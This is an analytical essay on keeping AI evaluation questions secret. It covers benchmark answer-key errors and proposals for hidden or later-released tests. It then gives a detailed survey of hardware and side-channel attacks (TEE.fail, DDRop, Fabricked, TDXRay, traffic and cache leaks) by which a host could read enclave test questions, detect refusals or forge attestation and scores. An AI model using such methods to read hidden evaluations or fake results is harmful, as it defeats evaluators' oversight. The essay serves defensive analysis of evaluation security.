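Few outsiders can check the FrontierMath benchmark for errors. Only 12 of its 338 problems are public, although OpenAI, which funded it, can see many of the rest. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20.

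In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

Epoch deserves credit for checking and for publishing an embarrassing number. But for a year and a half, the public had only the much lower estimate, and outsiders couldn't have found the problem from 12 samples and a score. SWE-Bench Pro's error rate isn't much better, so this doesn't show that secret tests contain more mistakes than public ones. But correcting a secret test depends on its owner deciding to check it.

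When errors in FrontierMath were corrected, scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. Corrections to other test sets have changed how models compare. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a cleaned-up version of GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

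Even if errors don't change the rankings, they matter a great deal in tests of dangerous abilities, where the main question is whether a model can do something at all. A wrong answer key would usually make the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. The best model on DualChem missed about a third of the questions, and outsiders can't tell how many of those misses were due to faulty questions. FedScoop reports that PhD-level evaluators reviewed the questions, which is reassuring, but expert review didn't keep errors out of FrontierMath.

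### Hidden answers and no appeal

Hiding only the answers can also prevent outsiders from checking a result. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six physics benchmarks with a team of physicists. The official answers to one of them, CritPt, aren't public. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32.3% on CritPt's 70 problems. The auditors worked out their own answers to 56 of the problems and, without changing any questions, scored the model at 82.6% against those answers.

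The choice of problems can't explain this gap, because even if every official success had been among those 56 problems, the official score on them would have been only about 40%. Ansari and colleagues think that most of the difference comes from the grading. That seems likely, but their own answers could also be wrong, and comparing the two answer keys would largely settle the question. On PHYBench, where they could see the answers, they found a grader that gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key listed the equal expression √6P/18.

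A developer that thinks a hidden test was unfair to its model usually has nowhere to complain. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that AI evaluations lack the appeals processes of important human exams. In the Gemini pilot, Google couldn't have challenged a grading mistake by AVERI. Trask and colleagues mention that AVERI representatives also sat on the working groups that wrote the grading criteria.

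The same problem affects government tests. In 2026, NIST estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models. Two of the nine benchmarks NIST used were held out, including PortBench, a programming test that a NIST centre had built. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the model did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's technical report suggests. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests, which is what held-out tests are meant to detect. But if PortBench has faulty questions, DeepSeek can't point them out because it can't see the test.

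Developers also learn little from a score alone. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse DualChem questions with high risk and low benefit, but found no such pattern. A developer would probably need to see examples to fix this. Once it trains on those examples, they are no longer useful as a test, so the evaluator would have to share a few of the failed questions and replace them in the test set.

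### Questions newer than the model

To prevent contamination, an evaluator can ask questions that didn't exist when the developer trained the model. Cruz and Aji give the example of LiveBench, which regularly draws new questions from recent sources. The evaluator can publish each batch once newer questions replace it.

Writing new questions takes a lot of work, and so does grading the answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a contest with only four entrants. Mathematicians in many fields supplied the problems, and paid experts spent two days together reviewing the proofs. Replacing questions frequently also leaves less time to find errors, and higher scores may only mean that the new questions are easier.

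Mathematicians can avoid some of this by using problems that nobody has solved, since these have no answer key to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 such problems, all public, which a model must prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. However, the best of the five models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%, so for now the test does little to distinguish between models. Someone also has to translate each problem into Lean correctly, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* states that its translations may contain errors.

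New questions don't remove the need for secrecy if the subject is hazardous. Experts would have to keep writing dangerous material, and every batch would be another file to protect.

### Generated variants

A program can also turn one question into many by changing its numbers, names or wording, so that a memorised answer no longer works. This takes little effort, but the program can fail without anyone noticing. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a rule meant to restructure sentences left the text unchanged in 57–93% of cases because it searched for phrases that the questions didn't contain. An evaluator who missed this would think that a model had handled new wording when it had only seen the original.

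A variant that changes the question may also change the right answer. *Jais 3* (2026) describes this problem with translated questions, in an audit of Arabic benchmarks that removed 5.3% of 69,168 items. Variants also help little with hazardous content. A question about making a toxic chemical is just as dangerous with different amounts, and an expert still has to check the new answer.

### Release after use

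Cruz and Aji propose keeping the questions secret only until the test is over, as the International Mathematical Olympiad does. A small committee would collect problems and publish a hash of the encrypted set. Developers would commit to one version of their model before learning what types of task to expect. The organisers would run every model with the same software, then release the problems, grading code and results. If they found a grading error during the test, they would disclose it, fix it and rerun everything.

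This answers most of the critics' complaints, because outsiders can eventually check every question, and developers can appeal and study their failures. It also reduces the need for an enclave, because a company that reads the questions during the test has already committed to its model and can't train on them in time to improve its score.

That last point is weaker for models that stay on their owners' servers, since the organisers can't be sure the owner hasn't changed the model. Cruz and Aji recommend reporting these results separately, with a lower level of assurance. Nobody has tried the full scheme yet. The organisers would need new problems every time, and a small set might happen to favour one model's strengths.

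For dual-use tasks, Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release or removing the dangerous parts. Delay could work for a software flaw that someone will soon repair, but a method for making a pathogen more dangerous may never become safe to publish. Removing the dangerous parts could also remove what outsiders need in order to check the answer. Critics of secrecy have no good substitute for a hidden test for such tasks.

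### How defenders would check hidden questions

Defenders of secret tests can accept most of these criticisms and still keep the questions hidden. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that transparency should apply mainly to procedures, evaluators' credentials and checks on validity, and not necessarily to questions still in use. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute criticizes a government plan to keep its whole testing framework, including the criteria, unpublished, but even he accepts targeted secrecy for details that could help an attacker.

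Public samples let outsiders judge a test's style and difficulty, and they can reveal errors if the owner picks them at random. Because 42% of FrontierMath's problems needed correction or removal, the chance that 12 random ones would all be sound is about 1 in 700. But owners tend to publish good examples that they have checked carefully. For a hazardous test, the samples that are safe to publish may also be the least representative.

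Independent experts could instead review the full set under a non-disclosure agreement. This seems the best answer, provided that the owner doesn't choose all the reviewers and lets them publish the error rate. The reviewers could also hear appeals by reading the disputed question and the model's reply, without showing the question to the developer. But it is difficult to find enough experts. Ansari and colleagues had a large team and still left out 14 of CritPt's 70 problems because they lacked people with the time and expertise. Each added reviewer could also leak the questions.

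An audit inside the enclave would need fewer people to read the questions. One method uses only the record of which models got which questions right. On a sound test, models that do well overall should usually do better on each question, so a question that breaks this pattern may be flawed. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a statistic of this kind to pick 50 questions for experts to inspect, and up to 84% of them were flawed. However, the method needs results from many models and could miss an error that affects them all in the same way.

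An AI reviewer could also read the questions inside the enclave and report only how many look faulty. This is technically plausible, since OpenAI and Epoch have both used AI to find errors on a large scale. But Trask and colleagues describe no audit of question quality in the Gemini pilot, and OpenAI and Epoch still relied on people to confirm the flaws. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI's engineers found about 50 more broken tasks than its agents did. An evaluator with a hazardous test set will therefore still need some experts to read it, and should at least publish how many questions they checked and how many they rejected.

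## Can the host break into the enclave?

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to read an evaluator's questions. They add that a cloud company couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the machine's memory, because the keys stay inside the chip. Since late 2025, researchers have shown several ways for a host to break into an enclave without the manufacturer's help. Most require somebody to open the server and fit a small device, but some AMD processors have also had flaws that a host could exploit through software alone.

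### TEE.fail

An enclave's data travels between the processor and the memory modules, and it can be captured on the way by an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one for modern DDR5 server memory for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and companies that rely on enclaves often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could capture data this way.

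The data on these wires is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted bytes. Suppose a program stores "B" as the answer to question 1, then later stores "B" in the same place as the answer to question 9. Someone watching the wires can tell that the two answers match, so if they know the answer to question 1, they also know the answer to question 9.

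Cryptographic keys are easier to recover this way than whole test questions, which are probably too varied to decode. When a program signs something, it may look up entries in a small table in an order that depends on the key. Chuang and colleagues matched the encrypted lookups to a list of encrypted table entries and recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature. The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's attestation system rated it as trusted.

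The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a burglar wouldn't have but a host does.

On AMD machines, the researchers extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key. AMD's newest processors can hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but this didn't stop the attack because the interposer reads the encrypted data from the wires.

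Intel's older SGX enclaves for personal computers were better protected because they varied the encryption on every write, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped this variation on servers to protect as much as 1 TB. It has indicated that it can't repair the encryption on existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence against physical attacks, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

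### What this does to NVIDIA's attestation

TEE.fail makes NVIDIA's attestation much less useful, without breaking into the GPU or stealing NVIDIA's keys. The evaluator trusts the GPU check only because the processor has attested to the software that performs it. A host with a stolen Intel key can forge the processor's attestation and then pass along a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in another computer, as Chuang and colleagues did.

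They tried this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in Intel's enclaves: a tool for running code notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. The Gemini pilot used a similar arrangement, combining Intel TDX with an H100, but nobody has reported trying the attack on the pilot's own software.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

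Two other research teams had already published attacks on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by some of the TEE.fail researchers, also works by observing memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap extracts an SGX attestation key with equipment costing less than $1,000.

Battering RAM interferes with memory traffic using an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls. This lets the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory, and it also defeats protections in AMD SEV-SNP. The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work.

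Neither attack applies directly to an Intel TDX machine with an H100, since TDX servers use DDR5. Intel also says an optional integrity mode on its newer processors gives additional protection against the redirection that Battering RAM uses. For about a year, an evaluator could reasonably have thought that DDR5 stopped interposers from altering memory, though not from reading it.

### DDRop

That changed in September 2026, when *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a device that makes DDR5 memory ignore selected writes. The processor then reads the old data as though it were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this because the old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor has no way to check that it is current.

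On Intel TDX, the researchers used the DDRop attack to put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. The effect on AMD SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attacker needs control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device that costs under $200. The researchers, from three universities and Google, have released the device's design and code.

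DDRop is also harder to notice than TEE.fail. TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, while DDRop's board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

### Fabricked and other software attacks on AMD

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, ETH Zurich, 2026) presents the Fabricked attack on AMD SEV-SNP, which a host can carry out without physical access. The host needs control of the hypervisor and of the firmware that starts the machine. A cloud company has both, and AMD's security design assumes that both may be hostile.

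AMD processors contain a small security processor that runs only AMD's firmware. As SEV-SNP starts up, the security processor fills in a table recording who may use each page of memory. Schlüter and colleagues found that altered start-up firmware could divert these entries so that they never reached the table. The security processor continued as if the table were complete, and the host could then write any entries into it.

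In one attack, researchers switched a running virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host ask the security processor to decrypt the machine's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and the whole attack took under two milliseconds. The evaluator checks the attestation report before sending its questions, so it wouldn't notice a switch made afterwards.

They could also start a virtual machine with altered software and make the processor report the hash of the genuine version. This part of the attack worked 100% of the time.

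Schlüter and colleagues tested only a Zen 5 processor, the newest generation, and did not try the attack on a commercial cloud. The summary in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also mentions only Zen 5, but the document lists fixes going back to Zen 3. The last column of the table below shows the lowest firmware security version an evaluator should accept in an attestation report.

| AMD processor series | Fix released | Lowest safe version |
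|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, with an extra mitigation flag |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

AMD's severity score for the flaw lists no effect on confidentiality, even though the researchers could read a virtual machine's memory. An evaluator who relied on that score could easily underestimate the flaw.

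The same laboratory's *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes Fabricked alongside BreakFAST, which also misdirects the security processor's writes but in a different way. A separate flaw, StackWarp, lets a host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine on Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. AMD released the main fixes for StackWarp in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

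This record might suggest choosing Intel, but some of the difference is due to what outsiders can examine. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test whether TDX has a similar flaw, because Intel keeps the relevant checks secret. They cite a review by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, which considered hostile start-up firmware on TDX and found no weakness. The reviewers also complained about the missing source code and specifications. (TDXRay, which does attack TDX through software, relies on side channels.)

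### Which attacks apply to an Intel machine with an H100

| Attack | Access needed | Platform | Result | Fix | Applies to Intel TDX with an H100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | Steals an attestation key | None planned | Not directly |
| Battering RAM | Physical | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Reads and alters SGX memory, and defeats SEV-SNP protections | None for the affected hardware; Intel's integrity mode helps on newer processors | Not directly |
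| TEE.fail | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 memory | Steals Intel's attestation key, and other signing keys on AMD | None planned | Yes, and it makes the GPU's attestation unreliable |
| DDRop | Brief physical, plus control of the server's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 memory | Forges attestation and enables debug mode on TDX; limited effect on AMD | No simple software patch | Yes |
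| Fabricked | Control of firmware and hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Reads memory and forges attestation | Firmware updates from November 2025 | No, but nobody could test Intel for a similar flaw |
| StackWarp | Control of the hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Runs code inside the virtual machine | Main updates in July and October 2025 | No |

### Losing one test set, or all the later ones

A host that reads an enclave's memory during a test gets the questions in that test. It has to read the memory again during the next test to get the next set.

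A stolen attestation key is much worse. Suppose a host takes the key from one Intel machine in January, then removes the interposer. In March, an evaluator asks for an attestation report. The host writes a false one containing the expected hashes, the evaluator's nonce and a public key of its own, and signs it with the stolen key. The report passes every check, so the evaluator sends the data key. There is no enclave, so the host can read all the questions on an ordinary computer. It can do the same to another evaluator in June without repeating the hardware attack.

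The evaluator couldn't trust the score either, since the host could run a different model or invent the replies. If the host were someone other than the model owner, it could steal the model's weights in the same way.

Fabricked's forgery is easier to guard against than a stolen Intel key, because it works only on a machine with the vulnerable firmware, and the evaluator can refuse to use such a machine. A stolen key works from any computer until Intel revokes it or the evaluator requires newer firmware than the key is valid for. The host would then need to repeat the attack, but it would still have the equipment.

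Chuang and colleagues also show that when several machines share a secret, stealing it from one can expose data on the others. Secret Network, a blockchain system, used one master key for all the computers that process its private contracts. The researchers extracted a private key from one computer, used it to obtain the master key, and could read the whole network's contracts. An evaluator can avoid a similar mistake by encrypting each test set with a new data key and sending only the questions needed for that run. A forged report would still work, but the host would get only the questions sent for that run.

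### Why the manufacturers won't fix the physical attacks

Intel and AMD replied to TEE.fail on the day it became public. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. SC Media reports similar replies to DDRop.

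AMD sometimes makes exceptions. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that requires physical access, which the company patched anyway as an extra precaution. AMD fixed that flaw with a firmware update, but the interposer attacks exploit the design of the memory encryption itself.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents a confidential virtual machine mainly wants protection from other customers, hackers and curious administrators. It can expect the cloud company to guard its own building, which the company has good reason to do.

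Relying on the host's physical security is much less reasonable for a secret test when the model owner is also the host, because the locked doors and security guards then belong to the company that isn't supposed to see the questions. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave separates who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Interposers show that this separation is incomplete, because whoever runs the chip also has to provide part of its security.

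The collusion claim is therefore wrong as a general statement. A host with physical access can defeat the enclave alone, and on unpatched AMD machines it could use Fabricked to do so without opening the case. The claim is closer to the truth for a patched machine if nobody who controls its software can also reach its hardware. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the system fails if a chip's secrets leak, but they are wrong that inspecting the memory would reveal nothing.

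An enclave is still useful against a model owner. The device may cost under $200, but employees would have to install it, alter the operating system and keep quiet about it. A company could say it left a log switched on by accident, but it would struggle to explain an interposer that way. A large developer seems unlikely to take that risk for a better score on a set of puzzles. Hazardous questions are a bigger worry because they might be worth far more than the equipment to a corrupt employee or a foreign intelligence service.

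### A neutral host and a guarded building

The simplest defence is to choose a host with no use for the questions. Such a host could still attack the enclave, but it would have little reason to. AVERI didn't have a host like that in the Gemini pilot.

This brings back some of the need for trust that enclaves were meant to remove, and makes the host somewhat like the neutral intermediary who holds both sides' secrets. The enclave still helps, because it reduces the number of people at the host who could steal the questions. TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's software as well as access to its hardware. A large cloud company can give those jobs to different people, so that one dishonest employee couldn't carry out either attack alone.

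If the test has to run on the model owner's premises, the evaluator could send someone to inspect the memory slots and watch the machine until the test ends. Measuring the memory's speed instead wouldn't detect DDRop, which doesn't slow it down. The inspector would also need to know where the processor had been, because the host might have stolen its key months earlier. The evaluator could avoid that problem by buying a new server and sealing it, but the model owner would then want to know that the evaluator hadn't tampered with it.

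### Checking which machine it is

An ordinary attestation report doesn't show who physically controls the chip. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre. In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation vouches for particular machines. Intel says platform owners can already use the certificates they hold to identify the machines they control.

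Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which the evaluator keeps a list of approved processors and refuses to send secrets to any other. Several blockchain projects are introducing such checks. A list would stop a host from using a key stolen from a cheap second-hand server, but not one stolen from a processor on the list. Proof that a machine is in Google's data centre also does little to reassure an evaluator who is worried about Google itself.

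The connection to the approved machine must also be secure. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker could let a user verify a legitimate server, then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected software behind a private AI feature in WhatsApp. It is unclear whether PySyft is vulnerable, so an evaluator should ask before relying on it.

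### Minimum firmware versions

Refusing old firmware takes little effort and works well against flaws like Fabricked, provided the evaluator knows which version to require. Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD on 3 August 2025. The first fix came out in late November, but AMD didn't publish its advisory until 14 April 2026, so evaluators had no public advisory about the fix for more than four months.

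Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud companies normally need to hear about a flaw before their customers do, because the companies have to install the fix, even though they are also the potential attackers. A short delay between the fix and the announcement is sensible for most customers, but it gives a dishonest host advance notice of how to break into an enclave.

Requiring a minimum firmware version also works only if the processor reports its version accurately. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC 7003 processors. AMD ties each key to a firmware version so that old firmware can't be passed off as new, but someone with the root secret should be able to produce the key for any version the evaluator requires. For a hazardous test set, it would be safer to exclude that series.

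Minimum versions do nothing to prevent TEE.fail, which worked on a machine with current firmware.

### Revoking stolen keys

A manufacturer can revoke the certificate for a chip whose key has leaked, and evaluators who check the revocation list will then reject that chip's reports. This works well if a thief publishes the key or sells it widely. But a model owner who stole a key to read test questions would keep it secret, and the forged reports would look genuine, so the manufacturer might never learn that the certificate needed revoking.

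If an evaluator discovers that the host has stolen a chip's key, it should assume the host has read every test set sent in reliance on that chip's reports since the earliest possible date of the theft.

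## What can the host learn without breaking in?

A host can learn a good deal through side channels without stealing a key or forging a report. It runs the machine and carries its network traffic, so it can see when the enclave is busy, how much data goes in and out, and often which parts of the encrypted memory the enclave is using.

The pattern of a program's memory use can reveal a secret. Suppose a program looks up each word of a question in a dictionary stored in memory. The host can't read the dictionary's pages, but if it knows that "virus" is on page 40 and sees the program open page 40, it has probably learned a word of the question. *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) systematically analysed leaks of this kind in Intel's older SGX enclaves.

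### Reading questions from the tokeniser

A language model's tokeniser does something very similar with every prompt, looking up fragments of the text in a table to turn them into tokens. It usually runs on the main processor, so the GPU's protections don't cover it.

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used this in *TDXRay* to recover prompts from a confidential virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. Their tool is ordinary software that runs on the host and needs no physical access to the machine. TDX lets a host temporarily block a page of the enclave's memory, and the host is notified when the enclave tries to use that page. The tool then checks which 64-byte pieces of the page are in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the host and the enclave share. The host can usually work out from this which table entry the tokeniser read.

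The researchers tested llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models, with two small models and no GPU. The program processed each of 500 one-sentence questions once. In another test, it processed 500 made-up personal profiles that included credit card details.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
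| Questions less than half recovered, out of 500 | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

For the one-sentence questions, they used another language model to tidy up the results, because a tokeniser looks up many fragments that it doesn't use. Most of the remaining errors affected single words or short passages, so a reader could usually still tell what the question was.

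The host must first find where each fragment sits in the enclave's memory, by sending its own prompts and watching what happens. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2, and the result stays valid until the program restarts. The host needs the tokeniser's vocabulary, which is usually public for open models, but not the model's weights. Tokenising a question during the attack took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 milliseconds with Gemma, a delay an evaluator would be unlikely to notice.

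The preparation could be harder in a secret test. A host can't send its own prompts if the enclave accepts messages only from the evaluator, and the evaluator can restart the program just before the test. But a model owner that also supplies the inference code could make that code process known text when it starts. Hornetz and colleagues also describe ways to locate the table with fewer prompts, so restarting the program helps but isn't a reliable defence.

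The Gemini pilot's protected GPU would not have prevented this leak if the tokeniser ran on the main processor, as is usual. Nobody has reported trying the attack on the pilot's software.

A host can also watch TDX closely by pausing an enclave after each instruction. Intel updated TDX to prevent this, but *TDXploit*, published in 2025, revived the method with over 99.99% accuracy. Hornetz and colleagues left it out of their tool because each step adds about 3.7 milliseconds, which makes the attack easy to detect, and because Intel had announced plans to fix the flaw.

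### Intel's and AMD's replies

Neither Intel nor AMD treats TDXRay as a flaw in its processors. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a notice about the research, calls the leak "architecturally permitted observation" of shared hardware and recommends preventing it in the software inside the enclave. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), published on 12 May, says the techniques are known and documented, and that SEV-SNP isn't designed to stop them. It advises developers to write programs whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

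According to the FAQ by Hornetz and colleagues, the attack worked on all three generations of Intel Xeon processor they tested. They didn't test AMD's processors, and their methods rely on Intel-specific features, so it isn't clear how well a similar attack would work on AMD's. Other researchers have demonstrated cache attacks on AMD's enclaves.

The manufacturers' replies are consistent with their published security designs, but they leave the problem to whoever writes the tokeniser. Ordinary tokenisers are built for speed, and their memory accesses depend heavily on the text. A valid attestation report wouldn't reveal the leak.

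Hornetz and colleagues propose two hardware changes. Intel could let a virtual machine prevent the host from blocking its pages, since many simple workloads never need the host to do so. Intel could also change the cache so that the host's probes no longer collide with the enclave's data. The researchers told Intel and several large AI companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, about the attack in November 2025.

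### What encrypted traffic gives away

Many AI services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. An observer can therefore record the sizes and times of many messages for a single reply, even though the text is encrypted.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, from these patterns. They tested 28 commercial models, using 100 versions of the target question and more than 11,000 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could pick out 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic.

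Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to sort prompts into six categories, such as code generation and mathematical reasoning. Their classifier was right 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. It also identified, with 97.7% accuracy, which of ten models had produced a reply. It might be less accurate on new prompts, because the data contained only 60, each sent to every model 100 times.

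The same researchers recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including fixing software bugs and analysing contracts, and identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. Agents reveal more to an observer than a single reply does because they make many separate calls to a model, with pauses while they use tools.

Neither study used an enclave, but an enclave wouldn't by itself change the size or timing of the packets. The host carries those packets, so it can see at least as much as an eavesdropper on the network. The topic of a test often isn't very secret anyway. A model owner that has agreed to a biology test, for example, learns little from traffic that suggests the questions are about biology.

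An evaluator doesn't need replies streamed word by word, so it can also avoid most of this leak by uploading all its questions in one encrypted file and collecting all the replies in another. Anyone watching the network then sees only the sizes of the two files and the time between them. The host may still see more inside the machine, for example when the processor copies each question's tokens to the GPU.

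### Finding a question by its length

The length of a question can help the host identify it if the host already has a list of candidates. Suppose the list has 10,000 questions, with lengths spread evenly over the 200 values from 101 to 300 tokens. If the host sees the enclave process a 180-token question, only 10,000 ÷ 200 = 50 candidates remain.

Suppose the evaluator pads each question with meaningless tokens up to the next multiple of 50. The host can then see only four lengths (150, 200, 250 and 300), and each matches 2,500 candidates. The padding adds about 25 tokens per question, or 12% of the average length. Padding every question to 300 tokens would keep all 10,000 candidates possible but add about 50% to the average length.

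Replies need padding too. If the host could also sort the replies into ten equally common lengths that were unrelated to question length, the 50 candidates would fall to 5 and the 2,500 to 250.

Real questions are less evenly spread in length. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,000 prompts that people sent to a chatbot. Knowing a prompt's exact length in bytes left as much uncertainty as a choice between about 46 equally likely candidates. For prompts longer than 500 bytes, that number fell to about two, because few long prompts are the same length. A virology question with a paragraph of background would therefore be easier to identify than a short factual one.

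However, a host usually has no list of the questions in a secret test, and it can't reconstruct an unseen question from its length alone. The danger is greater if the evaluator picked its questions from a larger public collection, or if an old copy of the test has leaked. TDXRay is more serious than any of these length leaks because it recovers the text without a list.

### Leaks to other customers

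When several customers share a machine, one of them may be able to spy on another without the host's help.

The best-known risk comes from the attention cache, which stores intermediate results a model computes while reading a prompt. If another prompt begins the same way, the model can reuse those results and start its reply sooner. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research in which an attacker on the same server sent guessed prompts and timed the responses to discover what other people had asked.

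A service can hide this by delaying every reply for as long as it would take without the cache, but then it loses most of the cache's benefit. In tests of a defence called *Mirage* (2026), full padding of this kind gave ordinary users a delay of 476 milliseconds, compared with 44 under a more selective default. Under both settings, the attack succeeded about as often as guessing. It is easier for an evaluator to turn off cache sharing between customers and accept some repeated computation.

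The processor's cache can expose replies as well as questions. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes how a program with few permissions can reconstruct the output of a language model on the same computer by monitoring the software that turns the model's tokens back into text. Much of the exposure comes from two widely used tokenisers, in llama.cpp and Hugging Face's Transformers library.

A customer using one GPU can also learn about a model running on another. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, timed how long one GPU took to read main memory while a model ran on a second GPU. They used these times to estimate the length of the model's replies, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ranking. For models that give short refusals, they could also tell whether the model had refused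 a request, with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on refusals and on answers).

In a test of hazardous questions, a host that could count refusals would know roughly how its model had done before the evaluator released a score. But the method works only if the model keeps sending a lot of data to main memory, and it failed on about a third of the fresh runs. When the researchers tried a common production set-up, which sends data in short bursts, they found no usable leak.

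| Leak | What the observer learned | Observer | Shown inside an enclave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | The text of prompts | Host | Yes, on Intel TDX without a GPU |
| TDXploit | When each instruction runs | Host | Yes, on Intel TDX |
| Whisper Leak | Whether a prompt was about one topic | Network eavesdropper | No |
| Traffic from models and agents | Type of prompt, model or task | Network eavesdropper | No |
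| Shared attention cache | Other people's prompts | Another customer | No |
| Detokenization Leaks | A model's replies | Another program | No |
| Timing between GPUs | Length of replies, and refusals | Another customer | No |

### What stays behind after the test

A host could also search for data that the test left behind and somebody forgot to erase or encrypt. This doesn't require sophisticated measurements.

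In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw of this kind in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. One program could read data that another had left in a small working memory inside the GPU, and the researchers used this to reconstruct a chatbot's replies. Apple fixed its newer chips, Qualcomm and Imagination released patches, and AMD planned an optional mode that would clear the memory between programs. The flaw didn't affect the NVIDIA GPUs that the researchers tested, so for tests on an H100 it mainly shows what can go wrong.

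An enclave's normal shutdown destroys the memory key and wipes the GPU, which protects any questions, replies and attention caches still in memory. Gu and colleagues list memory clearing among the operations that depend on traffic across the untrusted link between processor and GPU, but this doesn't show that a host has ever prevented the clearing.

Shutting down the enclave doesn't erase what its software wrote to a disk. The main risks are:

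- **Swap files.** When memory runs short, an operating system may move some of it to disk. The processor decrypts the data first, so the copy on disk is in plain text unless the enclave's software encrypts it again.
- **Crash dumps.** If a program fails, the operating system inside the enclave may save a copy of the program's memory to help engineers find the fault. That copy can contain whole questions.
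- **Logs.** Software for running models can record prompts or errors, even inside an enclave.
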